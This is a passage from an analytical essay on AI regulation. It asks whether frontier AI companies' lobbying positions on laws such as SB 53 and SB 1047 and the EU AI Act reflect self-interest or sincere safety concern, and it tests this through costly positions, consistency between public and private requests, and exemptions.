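Anthropic gave the companies' best reply when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that a law stops rivals from gaining an advantage by being less careful. A company can want such a law for its own sake and for the public's. The same competitive disadvantage explains why a company might not adopt the stricter practice alone, even though critics often say a sincere company would.

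Economic theory gives the reply some support. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts the AI to its own field. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and the developer then decides how safe and capable to make the AI. Suitable standards that bind both companies can improve both safety and performance compared with no regulation, because each company can count on the other to do its part. This is a mathematical result about simplified companies rather than evidence from real ones, but it shows that a rule can benefit an industry without regulatory capture.

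In the same model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the technology less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the developer leaves the safety work to its customers. Google and Microsoft asked for something similar when they argued that Europe should regulate the companies that use an AI model for risky purposes rather than the model's developer.

Developers can also reasonably say that someone has to explain the technology to officials, and Wei and colleagues agree that this makes some industry participation desirable. But the need for expertise only justifies giving information to a regulator, not letting the company choose the regulator's tests or decide when its own model passes.

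### What self-interest and sincere concern predict

Nobody can observe a motive directly, and a company with thousands of employees may have several. But self-interest and sincere concern would lead a company to ask for different things.

| What to look at | If the company is serving itself | If its concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Costly positions | It backs rules that cost it little or cost its rivals more | It backs some rules that would seriously cost it |
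| Public and private requests | It asks officials for less than it supports in public | It asks for the same thing in both places |
| Exemptions | It tries to exempt its own products and cover its challengers | It wants exemptions for companies and models that pose little risk |

Comparing a company's public and private requests is the most revealing test, because a company can sound responsible in public while giving up almost nothing. It is also the hardest comparison to make, because outsiders usually see private requests only when someone leaks them or a government releases them, and people are more likely to leak the embarrassing ones. A company's willingness to lose money on a principle is also ambiguous evidence, because it may attract customers and researchers who admire the principle.

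#### Costly positions

Anthropic's 2024 proposal that developers share liability for misuse could, in the worst case, bankrupt a developer. The company also gave up its Pentagon business rather than accept "any lawful use." The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* says this dispute intensified the debate over how law should limit the executive's use of AI. Giving up the business is good evidence of conviction about weapons and surveillance, but weaker evidence of conviction about safety regulation, since no law was at stake. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model for research would burden the leading developer most, although slowing everyone could also help it stay ahead.

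OpenAI supported yearly audits in Illinois, which would cost it little, and opposed more demanding evaluations in Massachusetts, as one would expect if it were acting in its own interest. Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have saved them money, though they may also have sincerely preferred one national law. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 against xAI's apparent interest, but he did so in a post on X, which took little effort.

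#### Public and private requests

Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI fits this description. It privately sought lighter rules in Europe months before Sam Altman publicly asked the US Senate for licensing. Some of that difference may reflect a change of mind, or a real preference for licensing over the European approach.

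To its credit, Anthropic asked in its letters for changes to SB 1047 that matched what it said about the bill in public. It did badly on this kind of consistency in October 2026, when the draft bill it had been quietly giving to lawmakers turned out to be weaker than its published framework.

Microsoft publicly proposed licensing in 2023 and two years later lobbied against much milder state laws. These positions are compatible if it wanted only federal rules, but it hasn't campaigned nearly as hard for a federal license. Google and Meta opposed strict rules fairly openly, so they mostly pass this test, though they have given little sign that they want binding safety laws. Too little is on record about xAI's private requests to judge it.

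#### Exemptions

Anthropic's thresholds would cover Anthropic itself and exempt most start-ups, which is consistent with sincere concern. OpenAI has lobbied for national rules that exempt start-ups and open-weight models, including some of its likely competitors, which counts in its favor. Less flatteringly, both companies quietly urged officials to review rivals with less capable models, though they had discussed a test that would let weaker models through quickly.

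Meta asked the White House not to impose export controls on open models at a time when it was giving its own models away, so the exemption would have covered its main AI products. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, according to Yew and Judge, and the final Act exempts much of it. Google gave innovation as its reason, and many independent programmers wanted the same exemption, so this case doesn't prove regulatory capture either. xAI's refusal to sign the copyright chapter of Europe's Code of Practice also suited its business.

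#### Positions that came before the business

It also helps to know whether someone held a view before it could make them money. In January 2020, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed "global regulatory markets" for AI safety, in which private regulators would compete to regulate AI under government oversight. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argued that this was needed because governments work much more slowly than AI advances and have little money for new kinds of regulation.

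Clark co-founded Anthropic the following year, and the company's October draft also relied on private evaluators, whom critics expected to be lenient. The 2020 paper makes it more likely that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in private evaluation, since one of them argued for something similar before the company existed. However, Clark already worked for a developer at the time, and private regulators could still be lenient even if Anthropic's leaders believe in them.
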